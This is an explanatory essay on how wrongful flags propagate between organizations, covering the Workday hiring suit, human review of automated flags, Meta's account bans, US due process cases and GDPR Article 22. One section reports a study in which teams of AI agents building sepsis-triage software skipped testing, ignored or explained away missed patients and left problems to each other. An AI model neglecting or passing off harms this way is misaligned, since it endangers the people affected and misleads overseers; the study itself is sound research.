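In opposing a class action by job applicants, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that more than 11,500 organizations use its software, that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer chooses and configures them. If so, someone who applied to 100 employers may have faced many different combinations of features and settings. That would weaken the case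 for treating all the applicants as one group, but it wouldn't show that the outcomes were independent. Pymetrics also used different models for different employers, and those employers' rejections still overlapped more than chance would predict.

Settling this would require evidence that tracks the same applicants across many employers, which no individual applicant has. Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the age discrimination claim. Applicants would struggle to rebut that from their own records, since rejection emails rarely describe the software the employer used.

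The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed people to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 a judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives March 9, 2027 as the hearing date. If the court breaks up the age group, its members would have to sue individually.

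### Chains of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may increasingly do the work at both ends of a decision chain. For example, a screening firm's agent could flag a customer to a bank, whose own agent could then close the account. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that using the same careful model at both ends doesn't necessarily make the chain careful.

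In one experiment, either a single agent or a team of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers, did the same job, with all agents running the same Claude model. One job was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

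To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data and less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they noticed, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points, but it fell to about 4 once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it.

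That is good evidence that the missing checks mattered, though other differences between the runs could explain part of the pattern. The second task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The gaps there were smaller, and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task poorly predicted its result on another.

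Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable solution combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any file in it.

The finding about missing checks probably applies to separate organizations too, though the size of the effect could be very different, particularly since the researchers tested only Claude models. The agents in the experiment had a common goal, a shared workspace and a single manager, and there were still problems that none of them dealt with. A screening firm and a bank have different interests and can't see each other's systems. But companies can face lawsuits and angry customers, which may make them more careful than the agents were. Arslan's simulation, in which each agent represented a different company, is closer to a decision chain, but it measured how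 well an auditor assigned blame afterwards, not whether the agents took responsibility at the time.

The solution is harder to transfer to Ruth's case. A manager could put one agent in charge of the whole sepsis project, but Ruth's bank and the screening firm have no common manager. A contract could let the bank's staff edit the firm's records, but then one bank's mistake could affect every other bank that buys the service.

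## Does a human reviewer at the end of the chain correct the error?

The usual safeguard against a wrong flag is to have a person check it. Ruth's first bank wrote that it had reviewed her account, so an employee may have looked at the flag and approved the closure. If she complains, another employee may look at it again. The first employee works through a queue of flags and hears nothing from Ruth. The second has fewer cases and hears her side, but only after the bank has decided against her. The table compares both with a reviewer at the screening firm.

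| | Approves the closure at the bank | Hears the appeal at the bank | Hears a dispute at the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The flag and Ruth's account history | The same, plus whatever Ruth sends | The fraud record, plus whatever Ruth sends |
| Time | Probably minutes | Longer, but the closure date is approaching | Longer, but the bank may not wait |
| Authority | Can keep the account open | Can reopen the account but not correct the flag | Can correct the flag but not reopen the account |

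None of the three has both the fraud record and the power to reopen the account.

### Approving a flag before acting

People often approve what a system recommends, even when they have all the relevant information. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

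About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favored men. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. They followed its advice as often as the other group followed the fair AI's, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and some people overrode it to suit their own preferences. (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who study officials' use of algorithms, call this kind of pattern selective adherence.)

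The professionals may have had a sensible reason to follow the generic AI. They earned money for good picks, and the generic AI was right about 92% of the time in the researchers' tests, compared with about 85% for the fair one. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. An employee at Ruth's bank may feel a similar pressure, since the bank loses money if a fraudster keeps an account and loses little if an honest customer leaves.

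In a newer experiment, *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), AI "judges" flagged faults in AI-made video ads, such as a product that looked wrong, and five reviewers accepted or rejected the flags. They accepted 75% of the product flags. But when reviewers looked at ads without seeing any flags, their answers supported only 46% of the AI's flags. If both figures applied to the same 100 flags, 54 would be wrong, and the reviewers would have accepted at least 29 of those, more than half.

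That may be too harsh, because people working without flags can miss real faults. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when neither could see the flags. With the flags visible, the same reviewer marked 59% of scenes, close to the other reviewers' 64%. A bank whose staff agreed this closely might conclude that they were accurate, when they agreed partly because they were all copying the same source.

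*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked whether creditors' requests met legal requirements in debt lawsuits where the debtor had not responded. With AI help, their accuracy on the date of the last payment, which affects whether the creditor can still sue, rose from 78% to almost 90%. They also did better on most of the other requirements. When the AI was wrong, though, they tended to do slightly worse than people who had no help.

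### What the reviewer needs to know

In each of these experiments, reviewers could examine the applicant's details, video or court filing they were judging. Employees at Ruth's bank can't examine the fraud record, so they would probably do worse. Asking them to be more skeptical wouldn't solve the problem, as some simple arithmetic shows.

In the earlier example, the firm flagged 900 fraudsters and 1,998 honest people. Suppose bank employees see only the flags and reject a quarter of them on instinct. They would spare about 500 honest customers but also let 225 fraudsters through, and 69% of the people they locked out would still be innocent, as before. Now suppose the employees could also see the fraud records, and as a result approved 95% of the correct flags but only 20% of the wrong ones. The innocent share would fall to 32%. Reviewers make the flags more accurate only if they reject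 wrong flags more often than correct ones, which requires information that helps them tell the two apart.

Research on judges supports this. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies on algorithms in court, describes a group of judges whose decisions were better than an algorithm's recommendations. The researchers collected extra details from the case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless and what a pretrial officer had recommended. Training a model with these details made it more accurate at predicting the better judges' decisions but less accurate for the weaker judges. The better judges were apparently using relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have.

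Extra information also helped in HMRC's child benefit pilot, where staff used payroll records to rule out some matches. Ruth's bank can similarly see years of her ordinary payments. These might make an employee doubt the flag, but they couldn't show that the fraud record belonged to another woman.

### Hearing an appeal afterwards

An appeal has an advantage over prior approval because the person appealing can supply evidence that the system never had. But the experiments on appeals mostly measure whether people like them, not whether they correct errors.

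Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment on ways to appeal a social media platform's decisions. When people could write an explanation, they used it to defend their behavior, add context and question the platform's policies, according to the summary in *AppealMod* (2023). But the design of the appeal made no difference to how fair people thought the process was. Reading the explanations might still have led a reviewer to reverse more wrong decisions, but the experiment couldn't show this because it measured users' perceptions.

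People still seem to want appeals. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), job seekers chose between imaginary hiring systems with error rates of 10%, 20% or 30%. An appeal mattered about as much to them at every error rate, although it should have mattered more at higher rates if they wanted it only to fix mistakes. Human involvement also raised the chance that someone would choose a system, by about 29 percentage points at the lowest error rate and 24 at the highest.

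Even a 10% error rate leaves many mistakes to appeal, so these job seekers may still have had mistakes in mind. But the popularity of a form of review is weak evidence that it works, because if people value an appeal regardless of how much there is to correct, a company could probably please its customers with one that corrects very little.

An appeal can also fail because the evidence belongs to another organization. Houston's school district ended some teachers' contracts because of ratings from a private company's statistical model, whose methods the company treated as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in a 2017 court case that they had no meaningful way to challenge the decisions, according to *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019). Even a sympathetic official at the district would probably have struggled to review the ratings,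 because the district could hardly check the company's calculations.

### Can a human check make things worse?

Ben Green, an American researcher, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people generally can't do the checking such policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore give flawed systems unearned legitimacy and let the organizations involved avoid responsibility. HMRC's child benefit scheme fits this description fairly well. Most of the suspensions were wrong, but HMRC could truthfully say that staff had made the decisions. The staff's involvement may also have kept the decisions outside laws on "solely" automated decisions.

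Human review may work under the right conditions. Reviewers need better information, guidance on when to overrule the system, and a record of how often their own decisions are wrong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for clearer guidance on overruling the AI. In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Centre also recommended continuous monitoring and giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

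A decision chain makes that last condition hard to meet. Once Ruth's bank closes her account, it never sees the honest payments she would have made, so it can't tell the employee who approved the closure that the decision was wrong. Even if she clears her name with the firm, the bank may not hear about it. The employee could approve wrong flags for years and believe that every one was correct. To detect these mistakes, the bank would have to leave some flagged accounts open, ask the firm for the results of disputes, or put flags it knows to be wrong into the queue and count how many its staff approve.

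Green's objection is therefore stronger against an employee's approval before the lockout than against a well-run appeal. An employee who sees only the flag adds very little scrutiny, but the bank can still tell Ruth that a person reviewed her case. Someone who hears her appeal and has the fraud record and her passport could correct the mistake in a few minutes.

### Meta's bans and appeals in 2026

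Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does its own flagging and closes the accounts itself, so it should find appeals easier to handle than Ruth's bank does. In March 2026, it announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026) that it would use more advanced AI for more of its enforcement and rely less on outside contractors. It said people would still make "the final decision on appeals of account disablement".

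Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception, but never said which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*. A week after she appealed, Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the rejection as automated and reports that over 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals.

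In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts, and told The Canadian Press that she could reach only chatbots, according to CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). Even a court order may not help quickly. A Brazilian judge ordered Meta to restore a small newspaper's account within five days or pay a fine of about $97 a day. Weeks later, the page was still offline and the newspaper hadn't reached a human at Meta, according to LatAm Journalism Review.

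It isn't clear from outside who decides these appeals. Meta's statement and the users' accounts could both be true if an AI recommends an answer and an employee quickly approves it. But the appeal would then have the same weaknesses as prior approval, because the employee would again be checking a recommendation. (The EU's Digital Services Act restricts fully automated appeals, so the answer can matter legally.)

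Meta disputes that AI is worse at this work. A spokesman said its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts The New York Times asked about, so those cases are poor evidence against the new ones. But a 13% reduction means little without the original error rate, and "mistakes" could include missed violations as well as wrongful bans. The total number of mistakes could also rise if Meta used the tools to make more decisions. If staff made 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions, the tools would make 870 in the same number of decisions, but 1,044 in 1.2 million.

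Meta's published error rate doesn't settle the matter either. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted, not of all removals, and the figure covers posts rather than accounts. With hundreds of billions of posts in a quarter, even 0.01% would be tens of millions of wrongful removals.

In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, considered a permanent ban for the first time. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* upheld the ban of an Instagram user who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Human reviewers had made mistakes in this case too. The journalist had to complain through Meta employees she knew, and the first review removed an insulting post but not the two threats.

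The Board was more critical of Meta's treatment of banned users in general. It received more than 750 public comments, many from people who said Meta had banned them without a reason they could understand or had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called these accounts anecdotal, and people with a grievance are the most likely to comment. But it concluded that appeals "are not effective" if they run a decision through the same automated process with the same inputs. The Board wants Meta to let users give written reasons and to prioritize human review in edge cases, but it doesn't ask for a human to decide every appeal. The Board currently has no authority to hear appeals from banned users.

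Cost is less of an obstacle to human review of appeals than it may seem. According to McConnell's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Meta disables billions of accounts a year. Having a person approve each of a billion bans, at one minute per ban, would take about 9,300 full-time employees. If one in a thousand of those users appealed, reviewing each appeal for ten minutes would take about 93. The real number of appeals could be many times higher, but reviewing only the appeals would still be far cheaper than approving every ban.

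Most of these bans involve one company, so they show little about how errors pass between organizations. They do suggest that an organization can have both the evidence and the authority to correct an error and still fail to do so if nobody with time to read the appeal sees it. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the US, lost her Meta accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. Meta restored them only after the Times intervened. Meta also sends some of its findings to other organizations. Its platforms sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to NCMEC in the last quarter of 2025, and restoring an account doesn't withdraw a mistaken report.

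The Board's own proposals could create more such chains. The Board wants social media companies to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence, which might have protected the journalist sooner. Its outline includes advice on telling real threats from rhetoric, but no way for someone wrongly flagged by one company to get the information corrected at the others.

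## What does administrative law require when one body acts on another's finding?

Courts were dealing with chains of decisions between organizations decades before anyone automated them. In these cases, police chiefs sent lists of names to shops, a detective put two parents on an index that licensing agencies had to check, and one government refused visas because another had objected. Judges had to decide whether the person affected could challenge the finding, and which of the two bodies had to hear the challenge.

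In the United States, most of this law comes from the Constitution's guarantee that government will not take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process. A court first decides whether the government has interfered with a protected liberty or property interest and, if it has, whether the procedures were adequate. People affected by a chain of decisions can lose at either step.

### Weighing the value of a hearing

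The usual test for the second step comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court case about disability benefits. The federal government paid Eldridge's benefits, but a state agency monitored his health. In 1972 the agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him he no longer seemed disabled. He replied that the agency had misdescribed his back problem and already had enough evidence of his disability. The agency kept to its finding, the federal Social Security Administration accepted it, and the payments stopped. Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing first, like the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

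The Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedures, and how much extra safeguards would probably reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

The Court ruled against Eldridge. Disability benefits don't depend on financial need, so the Court thought losing them for a time would probably do less harm than losing welfare. Decisions to end benefits usually depended on medical reports, which people could answer in writing. Eldridge could respond before his payments stopped, have a full hearing afterwards and receive the missed payments if he won.

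His case was also a decision chain, with the state agency as source and the federal administration as enforcer. A federal examiner who thought the state agency had been too harsh could only return the file, and the agency was free to repeat its finding. But at the later hearing, a federal administrative law judge could consider the evidence afresh. That hearing probably did more for people in Eldridge's position than the Court's discussion suggests, because it gave one official power over both the medical finding and the payment, whereas nobody in Ruth's case has both powers.

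### When is a place on a list a loss of liberty?

The harm from being put on a list is harder to define than the harm from losing a benefit. In January 1969 the police chief of Hartford, Wisconsin, posted a notice in the city's liquor stores forbidding them to sell or give alcohol to Norma Grace Constantineau for a year, according to the trial court's ruling in *Constantineau v. Grager* (1969). Nobody had warned her or asked for her side. State law allowed such notices against people whose heavy drinking impoverished their families or endangered others, and made it a crime to sell them alcohol.

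In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the law was unconstitutional. It held that notice and an opportunity to be heard "are essential" when the government puts a person's good name at stake. Three justices dissented only because they thought Wisconsin's own courts should have considered the law first.

Five years later, the Court limited that principle in *Paul v. Davis* (1976). Before Christmas 1972, two police chiefs in the Louisville area sent about 800 merchants a flyer with photographs of "active shoplifters". The flyer included Edward Charles Davis III, a newspaper photographer who had been arrested for shoplifting the year before. He had pleaded not guilty, and no court had decided the charge. A judge dismissed it soon after the flyer went out. Davis's supervisor saw the flyer and warned him not to get into a similar situation again, but didn't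 fire him.

The Court ruled that damage to reputation alone is not a loss of liberty or property. It worried that otherwise almost any injury caused by an official would become a constitutional case. For example, a person could sue whenever the police announced an arrest to calm the public. Davis might still have had an ordinary defamation claim in Kentucky's courts.

The two cases differed in legal compulsion. Wisconsin had taken away Constantineau's right to buy alcohol, while no law required Louisville's merchants to do anything about Davis. Courts now call this the stigma-plus test, which requires a person to show a government-imposed stigma plus the loss or alteration of a legally recognized right or status.

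The test fits decision chains badly because enforcers often act on flags voluntarily. If most of the 800 merchants had decided to keep Davis out, his daily life could have been more restricted than Constantineau's, but he would have had a weaker constitutional claim.

### An index with no way off it

Many chains fall between those two cases, because the enforcer has to look at the flag but doesn't have to act on it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered such a chain in *Humphries v. County of Los Angeles* (2009).

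In March 2001, Craig Humphries's 15-year-old daughter drove to her mother's home in Utah and said that he and his wife Wendy had been abusing her for months. Los Angeles detectives arrested the couple, and the county put their two other children in foster care. The next day, a detective classified the report as "substantiated", which put both parents on a shared list, California's Child Abuse Central Index. A doctor who had removed a melanoma from the girl's shoulder had examined her whole body three times around then and seen no sign of abuse. The prosecutor agreed to drop the case. One court then declared the couple "factually innocent", and another found the allegations "not true".

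The couple stayed on the index. California had no procedure for challenging an entry, and a substantiated entry apparently lasted forever. According to their notice, they were to write to the detective who had made the entry, but he had left the unit by the time their lawyer got in touch. A sergeant refused to change the entry, saying that the filing of charges indicated that "some sort of crime did occur". In 2003 the state asked the sheriff's department to confirm the entry, and a clerical worker did so.

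State law required agencies to check the index before licensing someone to care for children or placing a child with a relative. An agency that found an entry was supposed to obtain the original report and reach its own conclusion. California argued that this requirement protected innocent people.

The court thought it protected them very little. An agency with a small budget would find it easier to refuse a license than to reinvestigate a years-old accusation. The file it received would contain the detective's conclusion but, as far as the court could tell, neither of the findings that cleared the couple. Even an agency that believed them couldn't remove the entry, so the next agency would find it there too. Winning a court appeal against a refused license would not change the index either.

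The Humphries also met the stigma-plus test. The court held that a "tangible burden" on getting a license or other legal benefit was enough, even if the agency might still grant it. It found such a burden wherever the law effectively required agencies to check a stigmatizing list and investigate before deciding, or where agencies checked the list out of habit or under their own internal rules.

Another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, had rejected a similar claim about Alabama's register of child abusers. The Ninth Circuit thought the cases could be reconciled, because Alabama apparently allowed employers to consult its register but did not require them to. But the Ninth Circuit said it would disagree with any ruling that ignored what agencies do in practice. The difference between legal duty and practice matters for automated chains, because a bank might have no duty to buy a fraud score,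 but its software may still check one for every customer.

Applying the *Mathews* factors, the court found that California had a strong interest in the index but none in keeping false entries on it. The risk of error was high because investigators had to report every accusation that they couldn't call unfounded. The evidence of actual errors was weaker. A state task force reported in 2004 that about half of one agency's entries should be removed because the supporting documents no longer existed, but the missing documents didn't show that the accusations were false. In New York, which did have an appeals process, 75% of the people who challenged their entries had succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all entries that were wrong was probably lower than 75%.

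The court left the details of a new procedure to California but set some minimum requirements. The state had to notify people promptly and give them "some kind of hearing", also the title of Judge Friendly's 1975 article. Someone other than the original investigator should apply a clear standard to decide whether a name stays on the index. The hearing could take place after the listing.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the Humphries at a later stage in 2010, Courthouse News reported, but the Ninth Circuit still relies on its own due process ruling. In *Endy v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), the Ninth Circuit compared the index with another database, used mainly by the counties' own child welfare agencies. James Endy wanted a chance to challenge reports about him in that database, which already described them as unfounded. He lost, and according to Justia's summary of the case,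 the judges accepted that keeping even unfounded reports helps agencies protect children.

The two rulings are consistent. In *Humphries* the court did not object to investigators keeping files of hunches and partial evidence. But once California effectively required other agencies to consult the index, an entry became "in substance, a judgment" on the person. On that view, the right to a hearing depends more on how enforcers are required to act on a flag than on what the source meant by it.

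### One form and many copies

The Humphries knew which list they were on, but Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, had no way to find out. In November 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form nominating her for terrorist watchlists. One of her expert witnesses explained in Just Security that the form required agents to mark the lists on which a person should *not* appear. The agent did the reverse and mistakenly put her on the no-fly list. He learned of his error eight years later, while giving evidence in her lawsuit.

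In January 2005, airline staff at San Francisco airport called the police, who handcuffed Ibrahim and held her for about two hours. An official told her she was off the no-fly list, and she flew the next day. But at the end of the month the State Department revoked her visa.

The trial court's ruling in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014) quotes the emails behind that decision. An official in the visa office described a stack of cases, including Ibrahim's, with "virtually no derogatory information". The office didn't have time to ask each FBI agent why an investigation existed, so it would treat any investigation as a sign that the person might be ineligible. The writer of another email described the approach as "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and thought Ibrahim would probably qualify for a new visa.

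The FBI ran a central database that exported names to eight other lists, including ones that Canada and Australia used. Removing a name from the central database did not automatically remove it from lists that had already received it. When Ibrahim asked for a correction, she waited about a year for a reply. Officials wrote that they had changed any records that needed changing, but did not say whether hers were among them.

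Judge William Alsup found that due process entitled her to more. He ordered the government to search every list, delete the mistaken entries or mark them as wrong, and file sworn statements describing what officials had done with each list. He thought she had good reason to suspect that the form had caused her visa problems, but he didn't find that it had. The order is an unusually complete example of propagation of corrections, because the government had to prove that the correction had reached the lists.

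Such orders are likely to be rare. The government conceded that Ibrahim was no threat and that the entry was a mistake, so Alsup didn't have to decide what someone may see when the evidence is secret and the government stands by it. He also accepted that officials could keep the lists secret until they took some concrete action against a person. The Ninth Circuit later wrote that it took Ibrahim almost a decade of litigation, two appeals and a weeklong trial to get the order.

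She still didn't get a visa. Alsup had power over the flag, but he held that courts could not review the visa refusals, which she most wanted to change, and that state secrets also prevented a challenge. On the visa, he could only require the government to tell her the specific legal ground for refusal and let her apply for a waiver.

Similar errors don't seem to have been unusual. A 2007 Justice Department audit, which Alsup cited, found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of the 105 watchlist records it examined, though some may have been trivial. Of 388 complaints from travelers, 20% led to the traveler's removal from the watchlist.

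### Two governments and one visa

In European Union law, a composite procedure is one in which several authorities contribute to a single decision. For example, a country in the Schengen area, the group of European countries without internal border checks, may have to consult others in the group before issuing a Schengen visa. An objection from one of them can lead to a refusal.

An Egyptian citizen and a Syrian citizen living in Saudi Arabia applied for visas to visit relatives in the Netherlands. The Dutch authorities refused both applicants because Hungary had objected to one and Germany to the other, according to *EU Court of Justice strengthens obligation to motivate rejections of visa applications* by the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. The standard refusal form gave a single ground that combined threats to public order, internal security, public health and international relations. It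 didn't name the country that had objected or specify which threat the objection was based on.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on both cases in November 2020, in *Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*. A country that refuses a visa because another country objected must name that country and give the specific ground, with the essence of the reasons where appropriate, according to the Migration Law Clinic's *CJEU Judgment Visa Consultation and the Right to an Effective Remedy* (2020). It must also tell the applicant where to turn to challenge the objection. The Court reasoned, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that people need to know the reasons for a decision so they can defend their rights and decide what to do next.

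The other half of the ruling is less helpful to applicants, because the Dutch courts can't review the merits of Hungary's objection. In the commentary *No objection without substantiation?*, Eleonora Frasca concludes that the judgment strengthens the duty to give reasons but complicates the right to an effective remedy. An Egyptian who wants to visit family in the Netherlands may have to bring a case in Hungary, perhaps knowing only the essence of the accusation. If the visit was for a wedding, any court ruling will probably come too late.

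Even so, these applicants would be better off than Mr O, whose bank didn't have to describe the fraud markers against him. They would at least know who the source was and where to challenge it.

### Who may examine the finding?

The cases agree more about the source than about the enforcer.

| Case | What the enforcer's side could do about the finding | Who could change the finding itself |
|---|---|---|
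| *Mathews* | Return it at first, then decide afresh at a later hearing | The state agency or a federal administrative law judge |
| *Constantineau* | Nothing, because shops had to obey | The law provided no hearing |
| *Humphries* | Disagree with it, but not remove it | The agency that reported it |
| *Ibrahim* | Visa officers could investigate further, but courts couldn't review their refusals | The agencies holding each list, under a court order |
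| Schengen visas | Dutch courts couldn't review its merits | The country that objected |

There are good reasons to make people challenge a finding with the body that made it. That body has the evidence, and if it corrects the finding, the correction can help the person with every enforcer at once. A Dutch judge would probably struggle to assess intelligence from Hungary, and a Belgian judge might reach a different conclusion about the same person.

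Contesting an error at the source can also give a person better odds than contesting it at each agency. Suppose four agencies consult an index, and each has a 70% chance of recognizing that an entry is wrong. If their decisions are independent, a wrongly listed person has only a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of convincing all four. The agencies would also have paid for four investigations, and the entry would still be there for a fifth agency to find. One hearing at the source with the same 70% chance of success would give the person a 70% chance of clearing the error everywhere, provided that the correction reached every agency. Under *Mathews*, the hearing would therefore look like a good use of public money.

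Requiring enforcers to investigate can be part of the harm. Licensing agencies in California had to look into every entry, and the Ninth Circuit counted the resulting delay and suspicion as a burden on innocent people. The London magistrates, by contrast, criticized Transport for London for revoking drivers' licenses without investigating. The two views are easier to reconcile if the enforcer's investigation justifies delaying a sanction but doesn't replace correcting the source.

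The case for letting the enforcer's court examine the finding is strongest when the harm is urgent or the source is out of reach. A driver who can't work needs the license back before the dispute over the original report is settled. A court can also recognize some mistakes without the source's evidence. Ruth's passport might be enough to show a judge that the flag describes another woman, but the Humphries needed someone to reconsider the accusation itself.

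A rule that leaves the merits entirely to the source is therefore fair only if people can effectively challenge the finding there. California offered no effective way to do this, so the Humphries could not get the finding corrected even after two courts had cleared them. The EU ruling sends applicants to the country that objected, but how much that helps them depends on how quickly and thoroughly that country's courts review objections.

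### The limit to public bodies

Most of these duties bind only public bodies. In *Paul* the U.S. Supreme Court observed that Davis would have had only a defamation claim if a private individual had made the same accusation. Facewatch's list of suspected shoplifters resembles the Louisville flyer, but a private company runs it. World-Check is also privately run, and Finsbury Park Mosque had to sue its owner for libel.

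A private company doesn't necessarily take on a public body's duties by carrying out its orders. The airline had to deny Ibrahim boarding because she was on the no-fly list, but an appeals court held in 2008 that it was not acting for the state in the sense that federal civil rights law requires. She therefore could not sue the airline under that law, though she could pursue the government over the list.

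Due process still applies to a public enforcer when the source of the finding is private, so Houston's teachers could sue their school district over a private company's ratings. But a public body can buy a flag it cannot defend or correct.

A 2024 workshop of officials, technology companies and lawyers tried to address that problem. According to Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, the workshop's organizers recommended that US government contracts require systems whose decisions people can challenge, and that contractors not be allowed to use trade secrecy to block those challenges. They also wanted federal officials to extend the requirement to private systems, such as credit scoring, that the government uses in decisions about individuals. These proposals would cover only chains that include a government agency.

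The screening firm and the banks in Ruth's case are private companies, so she has to rely on her contracts with the banks, the law of defamation, and any statute that gives her rights against businesses. If they were US government agencies, and the law required the banks to check the firm's flags, she could argue for notice, a hearing at the firm, and a correction in every bank's records.

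## Can the GDPR's rules on automated decisions reach the source?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds private companies as well as public bodies, so it may help Ruth more than constitutional law. Most of its duties fall on controllers, the organizations that decide why and how to use personal data. If Ruth lives in an EU country, the screening firm owes her these duties even though she has no contract with it. But Article 22's right to contest an automated decision requires a "decision", and the firm will say it never made one.

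### The parts of Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The leading case on decision chains is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that lawyers usually call SCHUFA. The Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

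The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The decision must have a serious effect, and losing a bank account would very probably qualify.

The word "solely" causes more trouble, because a company can have an employee approve a sanction that software proposes. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed this in April 2023, in cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted that in 2021, but the appeal court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. Having an employee approve every flag therefore doesn't necessarily exempt a decision from the rule.

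The prohibition has three exceptions. A controller may automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. The preamble mentions laws on monitoring fraud and tax evasion as an example of the second exception, so a fraud-screening firm might well try to rely on that exception.

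Even then, the person keeps the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. Article 22 lists these rights for decisions based on a contract or consent, and the Court held that a law authorizing automated decisions must provide them too. The words "from the controller" matter a great deal in a decision chain, because the organization that made the decision provides the reviewer. Ruth gets a reviewer who can see the fraud record if the firm has made a decision, but if only the bank has made one, her reviewer is at the bank and can't see it.

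### The refused loan behind SCHUFA

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely consumers are to pay their debts and sells the scores to businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

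OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the law if the GDPR's rules on automated decisions didn't reach SCHUFA. People can ask a controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to give OQ that information, because it wouldn't be the decision-maker. The lender might have to, but couldn't, because SCHUFA had never told it how the score worked. Like Ruth, OQ faced one organization that was answerable for the decision and another that could explain it.

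The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score as a decision. No one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The score also had a significant effect because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU concluded that creating a score is itself an automated decision if the organization that receives it "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract with the person.

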